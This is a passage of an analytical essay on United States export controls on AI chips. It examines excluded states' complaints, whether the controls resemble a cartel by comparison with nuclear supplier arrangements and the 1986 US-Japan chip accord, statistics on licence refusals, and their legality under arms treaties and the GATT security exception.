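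Veja's *Governo brasileiro negocia uso de chips chineses de inteligência artificial* reported that Serpro, a Brazilian state company that runs many of the federal government's computer systems, is negotiating to install Huawei's Ascend chips in its data centres and the government cloud. Serpro says that it tested the chips in November 2025, that its plan to diversify predates the American rule, and that it will keep buying from Nvidia. The plan is therefore not retaliation, but it puts Brazil in a difficult position, because its locally owned data centres need a licence for Nvidia's best chips and BIS has warned that using certain Ascend models anywhere may break American law. The exception in that warning might cover testing an Ascend chip, but it would not cover running a government's data on one.

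Thailand's position is the least clear. The reports that quote the other governments name it as one of the five but don't quote a Thai minister, which doesn't mean the Thai government had nothing to say. American officials had considered limits on chips for Thailand and Malaysia as early as mid-2025, so the rule can't have been a complete surprise there.

### What NAM and the Group of 77 have said

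Groups of developing countries have used stronger language than these governments, but about technology in general. At its September 2023 Havana summit on science and technology, the Group of 77 adopted a declaration rejecting technological monopolies that hold back developing countries. The group also declared that states dominant in information and communication technologies should not use their advances to contain or suppress the legitimate development of others.

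Beijing describes the chip controls in almost the same terms, and the summit took place eleven months after the first broad controls. But the passage mentions the internet rather than semiconductors and does not name the United States. A government could support it with American chip controls, social-media platforms, or software prices in mind.

At their Kampala summit in January 2024, leaders of the Non-Aligned Movement (NAM) repeated their traditional concern about "undue restrictions" on exports of material, equipment and technology for peaceful purposes. China had borrowed this wording for its UN resolutions. It easily covers advanced chips, but the summit did not single them out.

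In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution, co-sponsored by more than 140 states, on helping developing countries build AI capacity. The resolution calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. The United States supported it, presumably because American officials don't consider their chip controls discriminatory in that sense.

None of these three texts mentions the chip controls, and all three predate the November 2026 rule, so a critic who cites them as the non-aligned countries' verdict on the controls is drawing an inference. Members of both groups would struggle to agree on anything more specific, because they want different things from Washington. India, the United Arab Emirates and the Philippines have joined Pax Silica, while Cuba and Iran are under American sanctions.

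### A rival's complaint and a bystander's

China complains that the United States is trying to hold it back. Perfect enforcement of the export controls would not resolve this complaint, because China would be held back even more without smuggled chips and rented foreign computers. Washington can resolve it only by relaxing the controls, which it has done slightly. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some weaker chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. On paper, a Chinese buyer of those chips now faces the same kind of review as a Malaysian buyer of the best chips.

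The five countries have a different grievance. Washington treats Malaysia as a gap in its controls on China, not as a country to hold back. The Jakarta Post used the phrase "collateral damage" in its editorial. Antonelli (2026), the director of a Brazilian institute, accepted in her column *Entre Washington e Pequim* that the security justification is serious and that no country has to hand strategic technology to an adversary. She objected that the listing signals distrust and makes ordinary trade permanently subject to political authorisation.

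To defend the five-country licence, American officials need evidence that chips are being diverted through these particular countries, and a reason to think that licensing local buyers will prevent this better than inspections or customer checks would. The arguments they use about China don't apply, because nobody claims that Brazil has a strategy of military–civil fusion or that Singapore is a military rival. Officials do have some evidence of diversion through South-east Asia. Besides the Megaspeed case, the United States has blacklisted several companies in the region, and the FBI has asked Indonesian police to investigate suspected smuggling, as The Business Times' *Indonesia assesses impact of new US chip controls on data centre investment* (2026) reported.

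These countries' complaint is also much easier to satisfy. Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia are asking for continued access, clear requirements and a chance to show that their buyers are trustworthy, and the United States could grant all three without selling any more chips to China.

Their moderate tone does not show acceptance, though, because a government whose companies have licence applications pending has good reason to be polite about the office that decides them. The Brazilian officials who spoke to Folha de Pernambuco observed that American control over the production and supply of these chips gives Washington great influence over the market.

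## Do the controls restrict supply as a cartel does?

A cartel is a group of sellers who would otherwise compete, but who agree to limit what they sell or divide customers among themselves to raise their profits. A single country can therefore dominate a market without belonging to a cartel. The members can be states, and the usual example is OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries that sets production targets for its members. Whether states have formed a cartel has to be judged mainly by this economic definition, because competition law offers little help. When an American trade union sued OPEC for fixing prices, an appeals court declined in 1981 to rule because it would have had to judge the acts of foreign governments.

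The agreement among chip suppliers is loose, while the one among nuclear suppliers is fairly tight. Even a tight agreement would not be a cartel in this sense unless the sellers profited from restricting supply.

### Two ways to sell eight units

Suppose a product costs 2 per unit to make and has two buyers, A and B. The number of units each buys is 10 minus the price, so at a price of 4 each would buy 6.

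If the sellers compete, they undercut one another until the price reaches 2. Each buyer takes 8 units, and the sellers cover their costs with nothing left over. If the sellers form a cartel, they set one price p for both buyers and earn p − 2 on every unit:

profit = (p − 2) × 2 × (10 − p)

Profit is largest when p is 6, halfway between 2 (where there is no margin) and 10 (where there are no customers). At that price the cartel sells 8 units, half as many as before, and earns 4 on each, or 32 in total.

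Now suppose the sellers compete but their governments forbid them to supply B. A still buys 8 units at a price of 2. Total sales again fall by half, from 16 to 8, but the sellers gain nothing.

| Situation | Price to A | Units to A | Price to B | Units to B | Sellers' profit | Levy revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Cartel | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 32 | 0 |
| B refused | 2 | 8 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
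| 25% levy on sales to B | 2 | 8 | 2.67 | 7.33 | 0 | 4.89 |

B would rather buy from the cartel than have the governments refuse to let it buy. Economists measure a buyer's gain as what the goods are worth to it minus what it pays. B's gain is 32 under competition, 8 under the cartel and zero if it is refused. An excluded state can therefore be worse off than a cartel's customer, even though "cartel" is the wrong word for its exclusion.

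The last row of the table shows how governments can start to earn income from denial. They now let B buy, but take 25% of the price. The sellers' remaining 75% must cover their cost of 2 per unit, so the price is 2.67. B buys 7.33 units, and the governments collect 0.67 on each, or 4.89 in total. The sellers still make no profit. The governments' income comes from their power to refuse sales, because B is paying for an exception to a ban they imposed.

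If the governments wanted as much money as possible from B, they would raise the levy until B paid 6. B would take 4 units, and the governments would collect 16. A cartel would choose the same price and quantity for this buyer and make the same profit, but the sellers would receive it instead of the governments. The levy would then be two thirds of the price, so the 25% levy is far below what a cartel would charge.

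### Who gains when chips are scarce?

The example assumes that many sellers compete and can make as much as anyone wants, but neither is true of AI chips. Nvidia has few serious rivals and charges far more than its chips cost to make, so losing a customer reduces its profit. This helps explain why it has opposed the controls.

Limited output changes the result more. If the factories can make only 8 units and both buyers can bid, they push the price up to 6 and get 4 units each, and the sellers make a profit of 32 without any agreement. If the governments then exclude B, A gets all 8 units at a price of 2. The sellers lose their profit, while A gets twice as many units at a third of the price. The favoured buyer gains, and for chips that mostly means American and allied AI companies, some of which compete with the excluded Chinese companies.

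Nvidia's account of its orders is roughly consistent with a shortage. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), which relies on reporting by TechCrunch, says that the investment bank Jefferies expected the November 2026 rules to cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by between $44 billion and $62 billion the following year. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, replied that its order backlog was long enough that total revenue would not suffer. Kress had an incentive to reassure investors, but if she is right, other customers will buy the chips that would have gone to data centres serving Chinese companies, and Nvidia will neither gain nor lose much.

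A critic could fairly say that such controls keep scarce goods for the suppliers' friends. This is a serious complaint, but it describes something closer to hoarding than to a cartel, because a cartel makes its friends pay the higher price too.

### What nuclear suppliers stopped competing on

The founders of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) did restrict competition, by agreeing not to undercut one another on safeguards. The political scientist Gheorghe gives the fullest account of why this matters in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), which approvingly calls the group a "highly effective suppliers' cartel."

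Gheorghe argues that a state that wants a nuclear weapon, or wants to be able to build one quickly, does best in a market with many sellers. Each seller fears losing the contract, so each offers a lower price, a better product or looser conditions. The looser conditions matter most, because an exporter that insists on strict inspections may lose to one that doesn't ask questions. The buyer doesn't need to hold an open auction, because even a seller negotiating alone knows it has competitors. She points out that a buyer with ten possible suppliers can form 210 different sets of four to play off against each other.

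The great powers want to prevent this, so they press the suppliers to accept common rules like the NSG's, which keep enrichment and reprocessing plants largely off the market. Suppliers can still sell reactors, because a state with a reactor but no means of enriching uranium or extracting plutonium cannot make the material for a bomb.

To test this, Gheorghe used documents from twenty archives to trace the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. Seven states acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, when suppliers competed freely. Two more did between 1975 and 1990, after the Nuclear Suppliers Group formed. Between 1991 and 2014, North Korea acquired nuclear weapons and South Africa gave up its own. Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell steeply after 1975.

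The periods differ in length, so the raw counts exaggerate the first drop. One new nuclear state emerged about every four years before 1975, one every eight years until 1990 and one in the 24 years after that. The slowdown is still large, but the NSG was not the only change. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had been in force since 1970, and the United States was pressing allies such as South Korea to abandon weapons programmes. Reactor orders also collapsed in many countries because of cost and safety concerns, which reduced nuclear trade regardless of what the suppliers agreed. Ten cases are too few to separate these causes very precisely.

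The cartel in Gheorghe's model is also more disciplined than the real group. In her account, a single member's objection stops a sale, but Russia sent fuel to India in 2001 over the objections of nearly all the other members.

Gheorghe uses "cartel" to mean a group of suppliers that agree to give up sales to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. Someone who quotes her to show that the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is a cartel is right about the agreement, but she does not claim that the suppliers formed it to enrich themselves. She also thinks the arrangement is fragile. In her theory, such cartels work best when one great power dominates and worst when several are bitter rivals. In her later book, *Market of Doom*, she warns that the conditions for a free-for-all are coming back.

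### Do nuclear suppliers make money from the restriction?

NSG members compete for one another's customers, which they would not do if the group divided the market. In 2009 a South Korean consortium beat a French bid and an American-Japanese one for an order of four reactors from the United Arab Emirates. All four supplier countries belong to the group. Lantis studied the surge in nuclear cooperation agreements at about that time and found that competition for market share shaped the suppliers' offers at least as much as strategic aims did.

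Prices may still be high. *Negating Non-proliferation* (Thew 2023) describes the nuclear market as heavily regulated and rather thin, and developing countries depend on it for expertise, fuel and long-term finance. When a market has only a few sellers, buyers can face high prices even if the sellers have not agreed on them.

A better argument for the word "cartel" concerns enrichment. A country that cannot buy an enrichment plant must build one itself or keep buying enriched fuel. Four companies do nearly all the world's enrichment, and the countries that own them (Russia, China, France, Britain, the Netherlands and Germany) all belong to the NSG. These countries' restraint in selling enrichment plants protects the companies from new competitors.

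The suppliers do gain from the rule, whatever their reasons for it. But the four companies do not appear to act together when they sell fuel. The price of enrichment fell by well over half in the decade after 2010, when the Fukushima accident had reduced demand, and a working cartel would have cut output to prevent that. The rule keeps out new competitors but does not stop existing suppliers from competing with each other, so it is a barrier to entry rather than a cartel.

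The same pattern exists in chips, where Washington has been more willing to let China buy some AI processors than the machines for making them. This policy would suit a seller that wanted to keep a customer dependent, but also a government that worried about military factories and thought a limited number of older processors did little harm.

### The chip agreement that did raise prices

Governments have restricted the supply of chips to raise their price, but that was in the 1980s, when Japan was the supplier. By the middle of that decade, Japanese companies made most of the world's memory chips. American producers accused them of dumping, which means selling abroad below cost or below the home price, and asked for duties on Japanese chips.

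The two governments settled the dispute in September 1986 with a semiconductor agreement. Japan agreed to monitor its companies' costs and export prices and to prevent dumping in the United States and other countries. In return, the United States suspended its anti-dumping cases. In a side letter, Japan also accepted the American expectation that foreign companies would win about a fifth of the Japanese market within five years.

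Japan's trade ministry had no law that set a minimum export price and relied on what Japanese officials call administrative guidance. It collected data on each company's costs, asked the companies not to sell below them, and could hold up their export licences. In early 1987 it also pressed them to make fewer chips. Memory prices rose sharply over the next two years, and the Japanese producers earned large profits. Strong demand for computers was part of the reason, so the agreement does not explain all of the increase. American computer makers were among the buyers who paid the higher prices.

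European buyers also faced the higher prices, although Europe was not a party to the agreement. The European Community complained under the GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization. In 1988 a panel ruled that Japan had unlawfully restricted exports through its measures on sales to third countries and its delays of up to three months in issuing licences. Japan had argued that its guidance was not binding, but the panel treated it as a restriction because companies had strong reasons to follow it.

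This agreement comes much closer to the definition than today's chip controls do. It limited price competition, applied to friendly and unfriendly buyers alike, and made money for the sellers. But it was a bargain between the producers' government and a government trying to protect its own producers, not a pact among sellers to divide the world market. Today's controls restrict who may buy but don't set prices, like the arrangement in the third row of the table.

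The 1988 ruling also weakens the suppliers' defence that their guidelines are voluntary, because it found that Japan's guidance did not have to be binding to count as a restriction.

### Charging for permission

American policy moved towards the table's fourth row in August 2025, when Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China in return for licences. Nvidia's chip was the H20, which it had weakened to comply with earlier controls. At the end of that month, Nvidia said the government had still not published a rule implementing the arrangement. Meanwhile, Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the next quarter. Fifteen per cent of that would be $7.5 million, a trivial sum for either party.

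The next arrangement covered the H200, a much more powerful processor from Nvidia's Hopper generation. President Trump announced in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy it. The government's 25% is formally a tariff, though people often describe it as a share of Nvidia's revenue. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and the importer pays the 25% when they enter the United States on their way to China, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. The chips probably take this route because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

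A tariff on the import value raises less than the levy in the example. If chips have an import value of 2, the tariff is 0.50, so B pays 2.50 and buys 7.5 units. The government collects 3.75 instead of 4.89.

The tariff was only one of the conditions. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the others, which BIS set in January 2026:

- Sales to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for use at home.
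- They could not reduce the production capacity available to American customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.
- The Chinese buyer had to follow procedures for complying with export rules, including screening.

The cap is more cartel-like than the tariff. In the example A buys 8 units, so a cap of one half would limit B to 4. B is willing to pay 6 each for 4 units, and because the sellers may not offer more, the price rises to 6, the cartel's price for B, however hard they compete. This time the sellers share in the gain. With a levy of 25% of the price, they keep 4.50 a unit and make a profit of 10, while the government collects 6.

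The second condition explicitly gives American customers priority, which the example with scarce chips only suggested. This priority has more to do with industrial policy than with Chinese missiles.

Most of this potential income has not materialised. In the quarter ending 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China. A 25% tariff on the whole amount would have raised $600 million, but the real figure is probably lower because the total may include other Hopper chips and the tariff applies to the value at import. Kress said on 17 November that Nvidia was no longer shipping these products to China, and the company left them out of its forecast (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent.

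The United States has charged for access to a chip when it could have refused access, which is how a monopolist behaves. Nothing suggests that it agreed the charge with the Netherlands, Japan or Taiwan, or that it shares the proceeds with them, so the levy appears to be a charge imposed by one government rather than by a cartel.

Still, the toll affects how other states, including the excluded ones, see the controls. A government that earns money from exceptions to a ban has a reason unrelated to security to keep the ban. The sums so far are too small to have driven the policy.

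### How often do suppliers refuse?

A restriction matters to buyers only to the extent that it keeps goods from them, whatever its motive. Suppliers usually respond that they refuse very few exports. Reitmann (2023), in *Reforming the ‘London Club’*, says that China's claim that export controls conflict with development is "easily disproved", citing, for example, the fact that refused exports made up only 0.03% of the EU's total exports in 2020.

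The EU publishes the best figures of any large supplier. In 2022 its members refused 813 licences for dual-use goods worth €0.98 billion, or 0.04% of the value of all goods exported from the EU, according to the European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). In 2024 they refused 487 licences worth €0.2 billion, or 0.01%, according to the Commission's 2026 report of the same title.

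These percentages are correct but nearly irrelevant, because they are shares of everything Europe sells, including cars, wine and medicines, which need no dual-use licence. It is fairer to compare the refusals with the individual licences that officials granted, each covering one exporter and one foreign customer.

| | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 813 | 487 |
| Individual licences granted | 17,072 | 18,549 |
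| Refusals as a share of the two together | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| Value of refusals as a share of all goods exports | 0.04% | 0.01% |

The shares in the third row are approximate, because some refusals may concern other types of licence. They are more than a hundred times the Commission's percentages, but still low enough that an exporter who applied in either year was very likely to get a licence.

European officials did not routinely refuse licences for exports to China. China was the largest destination for individual licences by value in both 2022 (€5.6 billion) and 2024 (€9.6 billion). These totals can include thousands of routine machine tools along with the few lithography machines that a Chinese chipmaker wants most, and they do not separate the two.

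There is nothing comparable for nuclear goods. Maletta and colleagues note that the NSG does not collect data on its members' approvals and refusals, so it is hard to see how the group could quantify its claim that refusals are few.

### The buyers who never apply

Even a perfect count of refusals would miss most of what critics complain about. Imagine 100 foreign companies that want a controlled machine. Sixty never apply, some because they have heard that officials will say no, some because they can't get an exporter to quote a price, and others because of the paperwork. Officials refuse two of the 40 that do apply, so the refusal rate is 5%, but 62 of the 100 companies go without the machine.

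Five per cent understates the effect of the controls because it leaves out the companies they deterred. Sixty-two per cent probably overstates it, because some of those 60 companies would have dropped out anyway for lack of money or because they found another supplier. To measure the effect, somebody would have to ask the companies that stayed away, and licensing offices have no records of them.

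The refusal rate can even fall as a control gets stricter. If a government announces that it will refuse every application for a particular country, exporters have little reason to apply, and the number of refusals drops towards zero. Europe's refusals fell by 40% between 2022 and 2024, but the totals alone do not show whether officials had become more lenient or exporters had stopped applying for licences they expected to be refused.

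Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. A company in that position has no reason to ask Nvidia to apply for a licence that Washington has said it will not grant, so its unmet demand does not show up in counts of refused licences. American law also keeps individual licence applications confidential, so most of what is publicly known about chip licences comes from companies and the press.

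SIPRI made a related criticism of the UN debate on peaceful uses in 2024. It said that delegates talked mostly about the share of trade that controls cover and the number of licences issued or denied, which did little to explain what keeps technology from the countries that want it. SIPRI's researchers thought that supplier restrictions were one factor among many, and that sanctions often mattered more than export controls. For example, a bank that won't handle a payment to Iran can stop a sale that needs no licence.

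### What stops a civil nuclear programme?

Another way to look for the effects of denial is to examine why nuclear projects failed. Maletta and colleagues cite four studies, one covering 166 countries, of why countries succeed or fail in building nuclear power. They say this research has tended to give the NSG and national export controls little role. It points instead to politics and economics in the country that wants the reactor, and to outside shocks such as nuclear accidents.

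That is good evidence against the broadest version of the complaint, that the suppliers' club keeps poor countries from having nuclear power at all. A large reactor costs billions of dollars and takes years to build, and many governments can't raise the money or keep a project going through a change of government. The evidence is weaker against the narrower complaint about enrichment and reprocessing, which the NSG's rules restrict most. A country that can buy fuel needs neither to run a power station, so a study that counts working power stations would not show that a country had wanted an enrichment plant and failed to get one.

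Suppliers also cite a correlation between export controls and trade. According to Maletta and colleagues, recent studies of trade data find that countries which adopt export controls take a larger part in high-technology and dual-use trade, as both buyers and sellers. Officials in some countries that recently introduced controls say the same from experience. The suggested reason is that an exporter is more willing to send a sensitive machine to a country it trusts to prevent its resale.

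This may be right, but trade could also lead to controls. A country that already trades a lot in advanced goods has more reason to write control laws and more officials able to do it. Wealth and a competent civil service would also produce both the controls and the trade. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare a country's trade before and after it adopted controls with that of similar countries that did not.

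The correlation also concerns a country's own export controls, while excluded states object to the controls that other countries apply to them. China has an elaborate export control law, but this has not made American officials more willing to let it buy the best chips. The finding is more useful for a country such as Malaysia, where BIS says it wants better controls, among other things.

### Licensed chips that did not arrive

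A granted licence does not guarantee delivery. In July 2026, Li reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that more Chinese companies now had permission to buy the H200 but that deliveries were negligible. Washington had approved sales to ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Republic World. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, while some 600,000 were still in Hong Kong.

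This time China's government was holding them up. It had withheld approval for large-scale imports because it wanted Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. The number of chips reaching China in those months was therefore not evidence of American denial. Beijing can argue that its caution results from the controls, since a supplier that has cut off its customers once may do so again. That worry is reasonable, but the United States had not refused to sell these chips.

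The uneven distribution of computing power is ambiguous in the same way. In a dataset that the research group Epoch AI published in April 2025, the United States had about 75% of AI supercomputer performance and China about 15%. The dataset covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's total, and companies have built so much since that the shares may have changed. Around the same time, Oxford University researchers counted 32 countries with AI-specialised data centres, which leaves well over a hundred without one.

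China's share is lower than the size of its economy and AI industry would suggest, and the controls are very likely part of the reason. The controls probably don't explain why most of the countries with no such data centre lack one. Few of those countries had the capital, electricity and local demand to support a large one, and most could have bought a modest number of chips without much difficulty. The November 2026 rule affects a group in between. Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil have investors who want to build, and whether a project goes ahead can now depend on an American licence. The rule has been in force for only a few weeks, so there are no figures yet on how many licences BIS grants or how long it takes.

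## Do chip controls breach a legal right of excluded states?

Excluded states that call the chip controls discriminatory usually mean both that the controls are unfair and that they violate a legal right. To establish the second claim, they need a rule that binds the supplier. The number of sales that a control prevents doesn't settle whether it is lawful, since a government may block thousands of shipments and stay within its rights.

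### When is unequal treatment discrimination?

In law, discrimination generally means treating like cases differently without a relevant reason. Treating buyers differently is therefore not unlawful in itself, and most disputes are about which cases are alike and which reasons count.

The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which hears appeals in trade disputes, faced this problem in 2004. Europe was charging lower tariffs on goods from 12 developing countries because they were fighting the drug trade, and India, which was not on the list, complained. The Appellate Body decided that Europe could favour some countries and still be "non-discriminatory" if it offered the same terms to every country with the same need. Europe lost because its list was closed, with no criteria by which another country could qualify. The ruling was about tariff preferences and doesn't govern chip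 licences, but its reasoning can be applied to any list of countries.

A supplier can choose among buyers by conduct, meaning what a buyer or its government does, or by identity, meaning who the buyer is. One way to tell the two apart is to ask what an excluded party could do to qualify:

| Criterion | Type | What the excluded party could do |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive safeguards, for nuclear goods | Conduct | Accept inspection |
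| India's exemption from that condition | Identity | Nothing under published criteria |
| Headquarters in China, for advanced chips | Identity | Move the company |
| The five-country list of November 2026 | Identity, based on a claim about conduct | Persuade Washington to change the list |
| American ownership, for buyers in those five countries | Identity | Sell the company to Americans |

Some criteria mix the two. China is in the American group of arms-embargoed countries because of a US embargo that dates from the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, so its place there is based on its government's conduct, but that conduct was unrelated to chips.

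Selecting buyers by identity can be reasonable if the trait used is good evidence of the risk and officials have no practical way to check conduct itself. BIS still reviews individual buyers in the five countries, but a Chinese company that wants the most advanced chips faces a presumption of denial, so its nationality almost entirely determines the outcome. That is discrimination in the ordinary sense unless military–civil fusion makes Chinese buyers alike in the risk they pose. Whether it is also illegal depends on what the United States has promised.

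### What the weapons treaties promise

Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty has counterparts in the conventions on biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993). As SIPRI points out, none of the three treaties obliges a member to transfer anything, and all set conditions for the buyer.

Article X of the biological convention closely follows the nuclear wording. Article XI of the chemical convention goes further by barring members from keeping restrictions among themselves that are incompatible with their obligations under the convention and that impede peaceful trade in chemistry. Members must also review their trade rules to make them consistent with the convention's purpose. China's UN resolutions took the phrase "incompatible with the obligations undertaken" from Article XI.

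Developing states have long argued that Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids the Australia Group's extra controls. The group's members answer that the convention also forbids them to help anyone make chemical weapons, and that they license exports to comply with that ban. No court has settled the dispute. Even if the critics are right, they can object to a type of restriction but have no right to a particular shipment.

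The conventions differ in how much an exporter can know about the buyer. The chemical convention has its own inspectors, and it bans trade in some of the more dangerous chemicals with states that have not joined. That ban depends on a state's conduct, because a state can gain access by joining and accepting inspection. The biological convention has no inspectors, so exporters must judge buyers for themselves, much as they do with chips. Its members agreed in 2022 to develop a mechanism for carrying out Article X, and a working group was still discussing it two years later, according to SIPRI.

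Like the nuclear treaty, both conventions promise civilian cooperation to states that give up a weapon. No treaty offers such an exchange for chips. A lawyer might argue that a processor for designing medicines is "equipment" under the chemical convention, but that would extend a clause about chemistry to a general-purpose machine. Even if the argument were accepted, it would not compel a sale.

### Is there a right of all states to technology?

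In its 2024 paper, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs argued that the right to peaceful use follows from every state's right to development and is not a by-product of non-proliferation commitments. If so, this right would cover chips as well as reactors, even without a treaty on chips.

A right that binds suppliers without a treaty would have to be part of customary international law, the rules that states generally follow and accept as legally binding. The evidence for such a right is weak. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that a state need not continue trading with another unless a treaty or some other specific obligation requires it. The Court did not regard the American embargo on Nicaragua as a breach of the customary rule against intervention, but it found that the embargo broke a commercial treaty between the two countries.

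The UN votes on peaceful uses don't establish the missing legal right. General Assembly resolutions can be evidence of what states accept as law, but the International Court of Justice said in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that many negative votes and abstentions weaken that evidence. China's resolutions received many of both, and many of the states that own the technology voted against them.

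State practice is also evidence against such a right. A 2004 Security Council resolution requires every state to control exports that could help to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. China itself accepts that states may control dual-use goods "as necessary". A buyer could do little to enforce a right that each supplier may limit when it thinks necessary.

The right to development comes from a 1986 General Assembly declaration, which is not binding. The United States cast the only vote against it. The declaration gives the right to persons and peoples, so a government would have to claim it on their behalf.

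Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a binding treaty, recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. The committee that monitors the Covenant has said that richer states should help poorer ones develop science and should share its benefits. But the right belongs to individuals, who hold it mainly against their own governments. The United States signed the Covenant in 1977 but has never ratified it.

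The argument is slightly stronger against Japan and the Netherlands because they are parties to the Covenant. Someone would still have to show that refusing to sell a lithography machine to a Chinese factory deprived identifiable people of a benefit of science, and that the Covenant's duty to cooperate extends to selling the machine. The case would be much easier to make if the refused export were a cancer drug.

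### What trade law requires

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), now part of the WTO's rules, binds both the United States and China. China's complaint against the chip controls relies mainly on two GATT articles. In *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, Jaffe (2026) examines both articles and calls the case "a close call".

Article I requires most-favoured-nation treatment, which means that if a member gives an advantage to goods bound for one country, it must give the same advantage to like goods bound for every other member. The article covers export formalities as well as tariffs. If a processor shipped to China needs an export licence and an identical one shipped to Norway doesn't, the shipment to Norway has an advantage. China can challenge the rule itself, so it doesn't have to prove that a sale was lost.

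No tribunal has ruled on how GATT Article I applies to security controls. Czechoslovakia complained in 1949 that American licensing treated Eastern Europe worse than other destinations. The American delegate said that Article I did not require uniform formalities for security restrictions. GATT members left that point undecided and voted only on whether the United States had justified itself under the exceptions, and Czechoslovakia lost 17 to 1. South Korea complained in 2019 about Japan's licensing of three products, but withdrew the complaint in 2023 before any decision.

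Jaffe sees another sign of doubt in the dispute over China's rare-earth exports, which the United States, the European Union and Japan won in 2014 without invoking Article I. However, the Chinese quotas restricted exports to the world as a whole, so there was no favoured destination to complain about. The omission is therefore weak evidence about how Article I applies to controls that do name destinations.

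Article XI forbids members to prohibit or restrict exports to one another by means other than duties and taxes, and it expressly covers restrictions applied through export licences. The United States could argue that the drafters meant only licences used to allocate quotas. But panels have treated licensing practices much milder than a presumption of denial as restrictions. The 1988 panel on Japanese semiconductors did so for delays in licensing, and a 1999 panel on India's import rules held that licensing restricts trade whenever officials have discretion to refuse.

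A 2012 panel on Chinese raw materials, however, accepted that a government may use licences to carry out a restriction that another GATT article justifies, as long as the licensing adds no further restriction. It objected to China's system because officials could demand unspecified extra documents. Under WTO guidance, members should also name the article that justifies each restriction they maintain, and the listed options include the security exception. This suggests that a security control breaches Article XI unless the exception covers it.

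### The security exception

Article XXI lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in three situations:

- The action relates to fissionable materials, such as enriched uranium, or the materials they come from.
- It relates to trade in arms, or to trade in other goods that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment.
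- The member takes it in time of war or "other emergency in international relations".

Nuclear suppliers can rely on the first situation. It has no equivalent for chips, so the United States would need to rely on the second or the third for its chip controls.

American officials have long argued that the Article XXI exception is self-judging, meaning that a member decides for itself whether it applies. Writing about China's complaint, Pagán (2023), the American ambassador to the WTO, said national security issues are "not susceptible to review" in the WTO's dispute settlement system. On that view, once a government invokes the exception, a panel can only record that it has done so.

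A panel rejected this view in April 2019. Ukraine had complained about Russian limits on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia by road and rail on their way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia claimed that the panel had no power to review its reasons, and the United States largely took Russia's side. According to *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*, a case note in a law journal, no WTO panel had interpreted the exception before. *The Russia - Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019), a commentary on a trade-law blog, reproduces the main passages, which amount to a test in three steps:

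1. The panel decides objectively whether one of the listed situations exists. An emergency means armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state.
2. The member defines its own essential security interests, but it must do so in good faith and explain them well enough to show that they are genuine. The less the emergency resembles a war, the more it has to explain.
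3. The measures must meet "a minimum requirement of plausibility" as a way to protect those interests.

Russia passed all three and won, but the panel warned members against relabelling trade interests as security interests. An American negotiator had told the drafters in 1947 that too broad an exception would let countries disguise commercial measures as security measures.

Later panels have been less willing to accept security defences. In 2020, one found no plausible connection between Saudi Arabia's security and its failure to prosecute a broadcaster that was pirating a Qatari network's programmes. In December 2022, panels ruled against the United States over its steel and aluminium tariffs and its requirement that Hong Kong goods be labelled "China". The Hong Kong panel said that an emergency must amount to a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations.

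By that standard, the United States would have trouble showing an emergency in its relations with China, because the two countries' presidents meet and they have a trade truce. The 2019 definition is easier to satisfy, because "heightened tension" describes relations over Taiwan quite well. Panels are not strictly bound by earlier rulings, so a panel could apply either standard, and its choice could decide this part of the case.

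Jaffe thinks the United States would do better to rely on the military-supply part of the exception. He draws on a test that the legal scholar Kentaro Ikeda proposed in 2021, based on how likely the goods are to reach a military establishment, how militarily sensitive they are, and whether military tension exists. Reports that the Chinese army has obtained Nvidia chips despite the controls help show that the goods are likely to reach a military establishment. But no panel has yet interpreted this part of the exception, and Czechoslovakia pointed out in 1949 that if anything that adds to a country's "war potential" counts as military supply, practically all of industry does.

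The exception probably covers a refusal to sell chips to a Chinese weapons laboratory. A ban on sales to all Chinese companies is harder to defend, since most of them aren't buying for the military. The United States would have to argue that, because of military–civil fusion, civilian sales indirectly supply the military. The plausibility test is lenient enough that this argument might succeed.

China would reply that the real aim of the controls is economic. Its complaint quotes an American statute under which export policy should help maintain the country's "leadership" in science, technology and manufacturing. American lawyers can answer that the statute treats this leadership as part of national security. The later decision to let H200 chips go to China in exchange for a 25% tariff is more awkward for the security argument, because the tariff doesn't make the chips less useful to an army.

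### What has happened to China's complaint?

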